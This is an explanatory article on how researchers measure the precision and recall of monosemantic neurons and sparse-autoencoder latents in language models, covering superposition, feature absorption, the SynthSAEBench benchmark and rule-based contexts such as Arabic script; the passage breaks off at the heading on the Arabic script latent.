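# Measuring precision and recall of monosemantic features in neural networks

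## Features, neurons and the two error rates

A monosemantic feature is a part of a neural network that responds to one recognisable property of the input and to little else. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by breaking them into components, have reported features for Arabic script, French text and DNA sequences, among other things. Such a report can be wrong because the feature activates when the property is absent or stays inactive when the property is present. Precision measures the first kind of error, and recall measures the second.

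### Tokens, neurons and latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately, and their hidden units are the network's neurons. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

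Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that this nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. The residual stream has no such step, so a meaningful direction there can span many coordinates.

Even so, many neurons have no single obvious meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated contexts. Here and below, a context is the property of the text that a unit is supposed to detect, such as "in Arabic script".

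The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may benefit from far more features than it has neurons, and it can store them if each feature has its own combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. Gurnee and colleagues found a small example while studying seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Three neurons in one layer fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly stay silent when only one of the two words appears. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair the researchers examined.

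Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because having more features than neurons means more than one feature per neuron on average. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data has four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. A research note on the Alignment Forum, *superposition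 is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists other causes of polysemanticity, such as features that do not overlap at all but lie at an angle to the neurons. Attributing a polysemantic neuron to superposition therefore requires evidence beyond its firing in several contexts.

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. This second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder takes the activation vector $x$ for one token and turns it into a (usually much longer) vector $f$ in which few entries are above zero:

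$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Its decoder rebuilds the original vector from those few entries:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

And training adjusts the weight matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and many papers call a latent a feature. The matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents.

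*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers both the ReLU autoencoder and the Top-K autoencoder, which has no penalty term and keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each token. In the Top-K design, a latent with a positive score is still set to zero if k others score higher.

Training finds sparse and accurate descriptions of activation vectors, but the loss doesn't refer to Arabic, DNA or any other context. We therefore have to measure whether the latents match anything a person would recognise. The same is true of neurons. Where a point holds for both, "unit" means either a latent or a neuron.

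A unit fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU units, but much less so for the neurons of many recent models, whose activation functions also give negative outputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most of the neurons' influence on later layers comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

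### What "monosemantic" can mean

In the strict sense, a monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature. Gurnee and colleagues use this definition and take a feature to be a property of the input that most people would recognise. They add that the definition depends on what counts as a single feature, and this dependence is a serious problem.

For years the standard example of a polysemantic neuron was one in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata withdraws the example, which he had helped make famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it and that rounded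 shapes lower its activation. If he is right, the neuron went from polysemantic to monosemantic because its description changed, with no change in its weights. thezvi's commentary on the essay, *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's summary that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion formally. They define a concept as a set of examples, so the inputs on which a neuron fires are a concept even if no human language has a word for it. Whether a neuron is polysemantic then depends on the human vocabulary. Taken to the extreme, this makes every neuron monosemantic, since each one detects "the things that make it fire". To rule that out, the strict definition of monosemanticity needs a list of what counts as a single concept, which nobody has.

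The claim that a neuron responds to "exactly one feature" is also difficult to test in practice because it covers all possible text. A Pythia neuron that seems to detect French also fires on French names in non-French text. One can count these firings as errors or say that the feature was never quite "French". Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a neuron might respond to a second feature so rare that random samples would miss it, and they regard strict monosemanticity as extremely difficult to prove.

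The share of neurons counted as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He says the 90% figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". thezvi cautions that this figure and the 1.7% are not directly comparable, and IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

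Researchers can also examine what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of when it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for the study of neurons, but it doesn't show how many unrelated contexts make the same neuron fire on different occasions.

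Most measurements therefore rest on a weaker, working definition that a unit is monosemantic if it fires almost exclusively in one context over the tested range of activations. This definition requires high precision but not high recall, so a latent that fires on one Arabic token in a hundred, and never on anything else, counts as monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues say they put more effort into measuring precision because it matters more for ruling out polysemanticity. If a unit fires only in one rare and specific context, it cannot also be firing on citations and Korean.

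Under the working definition, any unit looks good if the context is broad enough. Every unit has a precision of 100% for the context "text", and the citation-and-Korean neuron would do well on the context "citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean". The context therefore has to be something that people would have called one thing before they looked at the unit. With that condition, the dispute over the word matters much less, because we can determine whether a given latent fires almost only on Arabic script without first deciding about cats and cars.

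### Four counts and three scores

The measurement starts with a sample of text in which every token is labeled, by some method independent of the unit, as inside or outside the context. A token inside the context is a true positive (TP) if the unit fires on it and a false negative (FN) if it does not. A token outside the context is a false positive (FP) if the unit fires on it and a true negative (TN) if it does not.

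Suppose the sample has a million tokens and 1,000 of them are in the context. The unit fires 900 times, and 720 of those firings are correct. The other 180 are false positives. The unit misses 280 tokens that are in the context and is correctly inactive on the remaining 998,820 tokens.

| | Context present | Context absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 720 (TP) | 180 (FP) | 900 |
| Unit silent | 280 (FN) | 998,820 (TN) | 999,100 |
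| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the context that the unit catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{720}{900} = 80\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{720}{1{,}000} = 72\%$$

F1 combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \approx 0.76$$

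F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A unit with perfect precision and 1% recall has an F1 of about 0.02, whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.5. A low F1 does not show which of the two is low. Low precision may mean that the unit is broader than the context, while low recall may mean that it is narrower.

None of these formulas uses true negatives, which is a great advantage when the context is rare. The true-negative rate, the share of tokens outside the context on which the unit does not fire, is 998,820 out of 999,000, or 99.98%, even though one in five of the unit's firings is wrong. Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is 99.95%, but a unit that never fires would score 99.9%.

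Zhang and colleagues describe the same two errors in terms of sets. They say that a unit detects a concept if it fires on every instance of it, apart from cases of zero probability. This means a recall of 100% but sets no limit on false positives. The unit separates the concept if it also does not fire on anything else, which requires a precision of 100% too. They measure imperfect separation by the probability of either error, which is 0.046% (460 tokens in a million) for the invented unit and 0.1% for the unit that never fires. As with accuracy, both figures are small because they are fractions of the whole corpus, so a mediocre unit and a useless one look nearly alike.

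### What a balanced test set hides

Labelling a million tokens is expensive, so a natural shortcut is a balanced test set, with 1,000 tokens from the context and 1,000 random tokens from outside it. This doesn't change recall, since the unit still fires on 720 of the 1,000 positives, but it distorts precision.

Outside the context, the unit fires on 180 of 999,000 tokens, a false-positive rate of about 0.018%. A sample of 1,000 random negatives should therefore contain 0.18 false positives on average, which gives a precision on the balanced set of 720 / 720.18, or about 99.97%. About five out of six such test sets would contain no false positives and give a precision of exactly 100%. F1 rises from 0.76 to about 0.84, even though the unit is unchanged and a fifth of its firings on ordinary text are still wrong.

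The general relation follows from the definitions. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, meaning the share of tokens in the context, let $r$ be the recall and let $q$ be the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)\, q}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.001 this gives 80%, and with $\pi$ at 0.5 it gives 99.97%. If $\pi$ were 0.0001, or 100 tokens in a million, and the unit otherwise behaved the same, precision would drop to about 29%. Precision therefore depends on both the unit and the text, and a figure from one corpus may not carry over to another in which the context is more or less common.

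Gurnee and colleagues encountered this when they searched for a neuron that detects the titles of research papers. Using random tokens from elsewhere in the documents as negatives, they found one with an F1 above 0.95. But in raw text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. Section titles are a small part of the text outside paper titles, so the random negatives had included almost none of them.

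To estimate precision directly, one can run the unit over a large amount of ordinary text, take a random sample of the tokens on which it fires, and check how many are in the context. A few hundred labels are enough for a fairly good estimate. In principle one could instead measure $q$ on random negatives and correct for the base rate with the formula, but $q$ is so small that finding even ten false positives of the invented unit would take about 55,000 negatives. Another option is to choose negatives that resemble the context, such as section titles in the case above, but then the resulting precision depends on who chose them and how. To estimate recall, one takes a random sample of tokens that are in the context and checks on how many the unit fires. This sample is often harder to get than the sample of firings, since somebody has to find the context without help from the unit.

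### One unit, many thresholds

All the figures so far count any activation above zero as a firing. With a higher threshold the same unit gets different scores. Suppose that the invented unit's activations run from 0 to about 10, and that its correct firings tend to be the stronger ones:

| Threshold | Firings | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 720 | 80% | 72% | 0.76 |
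| 2 | 600 | 570 | 95% | 57% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 300 | 297 | 99% | 30% | 0.46 |

Recall can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold never adds firings. Precision usually rises, but it would fall for a unit whose strongest activations came from the wrong context. Each unit therefore has a precision-recall curve, and any single pair of precision and recall values is one point on it. Gurnee and colleagues note that one can trade precision for recall by moving the threshold of the classifier they build on a neuron.

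Some papers report precision within a band of activation instead of above a threshold, and the two can differ a lot. In the table, 150 of the 300 firings between 0 and 2 are correct, so precision in that band is 50%, compared with 80% for all firings. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script latent shows the same pattern in a real model. Its precision is 25% when it is barely active and 98% above an activation of 5.

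Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most in judging a unit, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive for deeper models. The finding of Tigges and colleagues about the extremes also supports this view. Weak activations are also often related to the unit's subject. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Under a strict count, all of these weak activations would be false positives.

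Still, precision measured only at a high threshold can hide a unit's errors. At a threshold of 5, the invented unit's precision is nearly perfect, but the threshold excludes two thirds of its firings, including more than half of the correct ones. A precision figure means little without the threshold and the recall at that threshold.

### The same quantities under other names

Terminology differs between papers, and "specificity" has two meanings. Bricken and colleagues use it for what other papers call precision, which is how often the context is present when the latent is on. In medicine and statistics, it means the true-negative rate. The invented unit has a precision of 80% and a true-negative rate of 99.98%, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the unit. "Sensitivity" means recall in both traditions.

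| Name used here | Question | Formula | Invented unit | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | When the unit fires, is the context present? | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | Specificity (Anthropic), positive predictive value |
| Recall | When the context is present, does the unit fire? | TP / (TP + FN) | 72% | Sensitivity, true-positive rate |
| True-negative rate | When the context is absent, is the unit silent? | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.98% | Specificity (statistics) |
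| F1 | Are precision and recall both high? | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.76 | F-score |

The direction of the test also causes confusion. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between starting from a human concept to find a unit that matches it and starting from a unit to find a concept that describes it. The two searches can give different results. In their example, starting from the concept "tiger" leads to three neurons, but starting from one of those neurons alone leads to both tigers and cars.

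The first kind of test treats the unit as a detector and checks its firing against labels on the text. The second kind treats a researcher's explanation of the unit, such as "fires on Arabic script", as the detector and checks its predictions against the unit's actual firing. Tigges and colleagues use the second kind, and report that their descriptions predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text.

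Reversing the roles swaps false positives with false negatives, and precision with recall. An explanation that described the invented unit's context exactly would predict 1,000 firings, of which 720 occur. A paper of this second type would therefore report a precision of 72% and a recall of 80% for the explanation. F1 is 0.76 either way.

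## Synthetic data with known features

On natural text, somebody has to decide whether each token is in the context, and nobody has a complete list of the features inside a language model. Synthetic data removes both difficulties. The experimenter invents a set of features, gives each one a direction and a probability of occurring, and makes each activation vector by adding up the directions of the features that occur. Because the experimenter knows which features went into each vector, they can tell with certainty whether a unit was right to fire or stay silent. Recall becomes as easy to compute as precision, because nobody has to search for missed cases. Each feature can also keep its own base rate, which avoids the distortions of a balanced test set. The experimenter also decides in advance what counts as one feature.

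### Monosemantic neurons in a toy network

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained small networks on data with 512 features. In most experiments, each feature was present with probability 1/64, so about eight occurred at once, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of neurons had to recover the original strengths.

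To measure how monosemantic a neuron is, they switch on one feature at a time at full strength and record the neuron's response. If $a_j$ is the neuron's response to feature $j$ alone, or zero where that response is negative, the score is

$$r = \frac{\max_j a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

This score is the strongest response divided by the sum of all responses. A tiny constant added to the sum prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten features scores 0.1. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. They say the exact cut-off is arbitrary. It is strict, though, because the responses to the other 511 features must add up to less than about a thousandth of the strongest one. Many neurons still pass it easily, and in a network of 1,024 neurons, the distribution of scores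 had a sharp spike at 1.

The score resembles precision but can differ from it, because it gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one and tests features only one at a time. In the training data, several features that are each too weak to make a neuron fire can do so together, so even a neuron with a score of 1 may have false positives. The score also doesn't measure recall. Jermyn and colleagues found that their monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably suppress interference from unrelated features. But a negative bias also keeps the neuron from firing when its own feature is only weakly present.

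Their most important result is that networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for a large fraction of the features. When the researchers initialized the biases at about −1, they got highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. Even very monosemantic networks still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

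### When a lower loss favours polysemantic neurons

The networks in that comparison had twice as many neurons as features, whereas a language model probably has far fewer neurons than features. Bricken and colleagues tried to make language models monosemantic by training them with very sparse activations, even allowing only one active neuron at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

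They explain the failure with their example of the single on-off neuron, which reaches a lower loss when it covers two of four mutually exclusive features than when it covers one. Training therefore favours covering two, even though this lowers the neuron's precision as a detector of feature A from 100% to 50%. Its recall is 100% in both cases.

The same calculation works for any number of features. With $n$ equally common features, of which the neuron covers $m$, the loss is

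$$L(m) = \frac{m}{n}\ln m + \frac{n-m}{n}\ln(n-m)$$

This is smallest at $m = n/2$, because a neuron that is on half the time carries the most information. With 1,000 such features, a single neuron would minimize it by firing on 500 of them.

The argument depends on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, which rewards a vague prediction about many features over a precise prediction about one. Under squared error, which Jermyn and colleagues used, a monosemantic and a polysemantic solution can be equally good. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes in architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Their autoencoders avoid this particular problem because they train on squared error.

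Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, had considerably more success by limiting the number of connections instead of allowing only a few active neurons. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, but up to a quarter of the activations can be. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels. They trained the models on Python code with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the models face the pressure that Bricken and colleagues describe.

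For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its loss on the task at a fixed target. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the one left in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In the circuit that closes a quoted string, one neuron is positive on both single and double quotation marks, while another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. The researchers also checked such interpretations on the whole training distribution, where some nodes (neurons or single channels) were exactly monosemantic and others were not. For harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

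So the claim that language models cannot be made *fully* monosemantic still stands, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may help a network. But changing the architecture can evidently make models much more monosemantic than the one-neuron example suggests. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also supports this, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also measure interpretability mainly by circuit size, which can't be converted into precision or recall.

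### Absorption

Sparse autoencoders have their own problem, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so the child feature "short" never appears without the parent feature "starts with S".

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing the parent and the child. The activation vector is $p$ when only the parent is present and $p + c$ when both are. With one latent for $p$ and another for $c$, two latents have to be active whenever the child is present. The autoencoder can reduce this to one if the child's latent outputs $p + c$ by itself. The parent's latent must then be inactive when the child is present. Its encoder achieves this by using the direction $p - c$ instead of $p$, which gives 1 on the input $p$ and 0 on the input $p + c$.

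| Features present | Separate latents (parent's, child's) | With absorption (parent's, child's) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both solutions rebuild every input exactly, so the reconstruction term of the loss is zero for both, and the sparsity penalty decides. Chanin and colleagues prove this for all degrees of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where the parent's latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ when the child is present. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the average sum of the two activations is

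$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training pushes towards full absorption.

If the child is present in 30% of the parent's cases, the activations add up to an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 = 1.3 per case without absorption and 1.0 with full absorption. (If the decoder's columns must have length one, the child's latent has to fire at √2 instead of 1, which raises the average with full absorption to about 1.12, still below 1.3.) With full absorption, the parent's latent fires only when the parent is present, but in just 70% of those cases, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 70%, and its F1 is 0.82.

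Someone who checked only the cases where the parent's latent fires would find no mistakes. The child's latent detects the child perfectly, although its output also includes the parent's direction. No information is lost, since the parent is present exactly when one of the two latents fires, but neither latent alone detects the parent reliably. The recall of the parent's latent falls further as more children have latents of their own. If these children together accounted for 90% of the parent's cases, full absorption would reduce that recall to 10%.

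Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. The parent occurred in 25% of samples and each other feature in 5%. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the child could occur only with the parent, the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child occurred. The child was present in a fifth of the samples containing the parent, so the latent's recall was 80%.

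Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at 0.22 on a sample that contained both features at full strength, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone. It did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The activation of 0.22 counts as a miss only if the threshold is higher. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on samples with both features. Absorption also occurs in autoencoders that cap the number of active latents without penalizing activations, presumably because each latent saved can be used for another feature. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

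### Too few active latents, or too many

L0, the average number of active latents, affects precision and recall even when the features have no parent-child relationships. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on data with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 of the features were present at a time.

Counting alone explains part of the effect. Suppose each latent stands for a different feature. If only 5 latents are active when 11 features are present, at least 6 features go undetected, so recall over all latents together is at most 5/11, or 45%. If 18 latents are active, at least 7 of them fire when their feature is absent, so precision is at most 11/18, or 61%. Precision and recall can both be perfect only at an L0 of 11.

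A wrong L0 also changes what the latents learn. Suppose only one latent can be active, the latent for feature A fires, and feature B is also present in 60% of those cases. If the latent outputs A alone, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present, or 0.6 on average. If it outputs A plus 0.6 of B, the error is 0.16 when B is present and 0.36 when it isn't, or 0.24 on average. Mixing in a correlated feature reduces the error, even though the latent no longer represents A alone.

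On the toy data, the trained autoencoder also had a lower error than one built by hand from the true features. At an L0 of 5, their mean squared errors were 2.73 and 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training does not settle on it, wherever it starts. When they started a smaller experiment from the correct solution, the latents took on a positive component of a feature that tended to occur with their own and a negative component of one that tended not to. They warn that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" in this way.

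An L0 that was too high also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, while an L0 that was too low affected every latent. Autoencoders that started with too many active latents and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started with too few and went up never fully learned them. With a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the value at which the decoder's columns are least similar to each other, which was the correct value in the toy data.

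### SynthSAEBench

These toy datasets are tiny, and each isolates one difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combine the difficulties at a much larger scale, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. They generate each activation vector in several steps:

1. They draw which features fire, with weak correlations among them. Base rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
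2. They draw a strength for each feature that fires, with a mean between 4 and 5.
3. They apply a hierarchy of 128 trees that contains 10,880 of the features. A child can fire only with its parent, at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, and the child's strength scales with the parent's.
4. They multiply each feature's direction by its strength, add up the results and add a constant vector.

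Each sample has 34 active features on average. So many feature directions must overlap in 768 dimensions, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because autoencoders for language models are presumably also too small to have a latent for every feature. They trained five architectures on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value.

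| Architecture | How it limits the active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard L1 | Penalises the sum of the activations |
| JumpReLU | Sets activations below a learned threshold to zero |
| BatchTopK | Keeps only the highest activations in a batch of samples |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each also rebuild the input without the rest |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next |

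To score a latent, they compare its decoder column with all 16,384 true directions and assign it the feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity. A latent counts as firing if its activation is above zero. They then compute precision, recall and F1 for each latent against its assigned feature and average over the latents, so a latent for a rare feature counts as much as one for a common feature. Two latents may be assigned the same feature, and a latent is assigned its most similar feature even if the match is poor. They also report the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.

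No architecture came close to a perfect F1 at any L0. The best, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88, which could result from, for example, 88% precision and 88% recall, or 100% precision and 79% recall. As L0 rose, recall increased and precision fell, as expected from the counting argument and as earlier studies had found in language models.

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from the true labels. The probes had a mean precision of 98.0%, a recall of 96.8% and an F1 of 0.974. A linear classifier can therefore detect most features in the same vectors almost perfectly, so the overlap between features can't be the main reason for the autoencoders' errors. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they covered only the 4,096 most common features and had a threshold tuned separately for each, while the latents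 had to use a threshold of zero. The probes' accuracy was 99.98%, which again shows that accuracy is not very informative for rare features.

### Better reconstruction, worse latents

Choosing an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs its input at a given L0, as researchers often do, would have led to the wrong choice on SynthSAEBench. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and poor matches to the true directions. Matryoshka had the best latents by both measures despite its poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on every measure, and nearly identical in F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25.

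Matryoshka may succeed partly because its training objective discourages absorption. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a parent's latent among them must fire even when a child's latent further down the list also fires. This makes reconstruction less efficient, since the autoencoder loses some of the benefit of absorption and mixing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions meaning more overlap between features. More overlap improved Matching Pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its F1 and its match to the true directions. For the other architectures, reconstruction got worse, as expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation is that Matching Pursuit's step-by-step selection is flexible enough to exploit accidental overlaps, so it can approximate a vector well with latents for features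 that aren't in it.

Correlated features had a similar but milder effect. With stronger correlations, most architectures explained more of the variance, but F1 fell slightly. In another test, making the features' strengths more variable improved every architecture's directions but lowered its F1. This is probably because very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap. A latent can therefore point in the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so comparing directions cannot replace counting errors.

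### What the design assumes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are linear directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark, so the researchers argue that an architecture that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This is a strong argument against blaming all of the autoencoders' failures on nonlinear features, but only if the benchmark is no harder than a real model in other respects. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, or how correlated, hierarchical and overlapping the features should be. If real features overlap less than the synthetic ones, for instance, some of the errors might not occur in a real model.

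Several patterns in the benchmark results match those in language models, including the ranking of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, the advantage of probes and the effect of L0. This supports using the benchmark to compare designs and find out why they fail, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder would reach an F1 near 0.88 on a real model.

A good score on SynthSAEBench would prove less than a bad one. The benchmark doesn't test cases where a language model represents a property along a curve or a surface, so that there is no single direction to compare a latent with. Its features are also either clearly present or clearly absent, while many properties of text are matters of degree. And because its features have no meaning, the benchmark can't show whether an autoencoder's latents would correspond to anything a person recognises, such as Arabic script or French.

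## Contexts defined by a rule: scripts, DNA and base64

Synthetic features have no meaning, but a few properties of real text are almost as easy to check. A short program can tell from the characters alone whether a word is in Arabic script. It can therefore label millions of tokens of ordinary text, with every context at its natural base rate. Bricken and colleagues used such rules to test four latents, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. (Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image in an email, with 64 ordinary characters.)

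The transformer has one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained the autoencoder, which has 4,096 latents, on about 8 billion of the MLP layer's activation vectors. For each context, they mainly studied the latent most active in it.

### A score computed from characters

Bricken and colleagues call such a rule a computational proxy. It gives a string $s$ of one or more tokens the score

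$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

where $P(s \mid \text{context})$ is the probability of the string within the context and $P(s)$ is its probability in the corpus as a whole. A score above zero means that the string is more likely in the context than in text at large. Earlier tokens can influence a latent, so the researchers score several strings that end at the same token and keep the highest score. They chose a logarithm because each latent in this model has a roughly linear effect on the logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. They therefore expected activations to track log-likelihoods.

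They estimate $P(s)$ by multiplying the corpus frequencies of the tokens in $s$. For DNA, they assume a random sequence of A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. For base64, they give each of the 64 permitted characters probability 1/64 and any other character probability $10^{-10}$, so a single forbidden character nearly rules out base64.

This kind of score can misclassify short strings. Suppose "CAT" makes up one in a million tokens. Random DNA produces those three letters with probability 1/64, which is about 16,000 times higher, so the proxy would label "CAT" as DNA even in a headline about pets. The researchers therefore always score at least two tokens at a time for DNA.

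The proxies for scripts need no model of spelling, because Bayes' rule simplifies the ratio:

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character of $s$ is in one of these blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Since $P(\text{Arabic})$ is about 0.0013, the score in natural logarithms is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. Only tokens that are fragments of a character get scores in between. For example, the tokenizer splits the letter ث into two tokens. For each fragment, the researchers sample its occurrences and use the share in Arabic script as $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$.

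The rule wrongly counts spaces and punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

### The Arabic script latent

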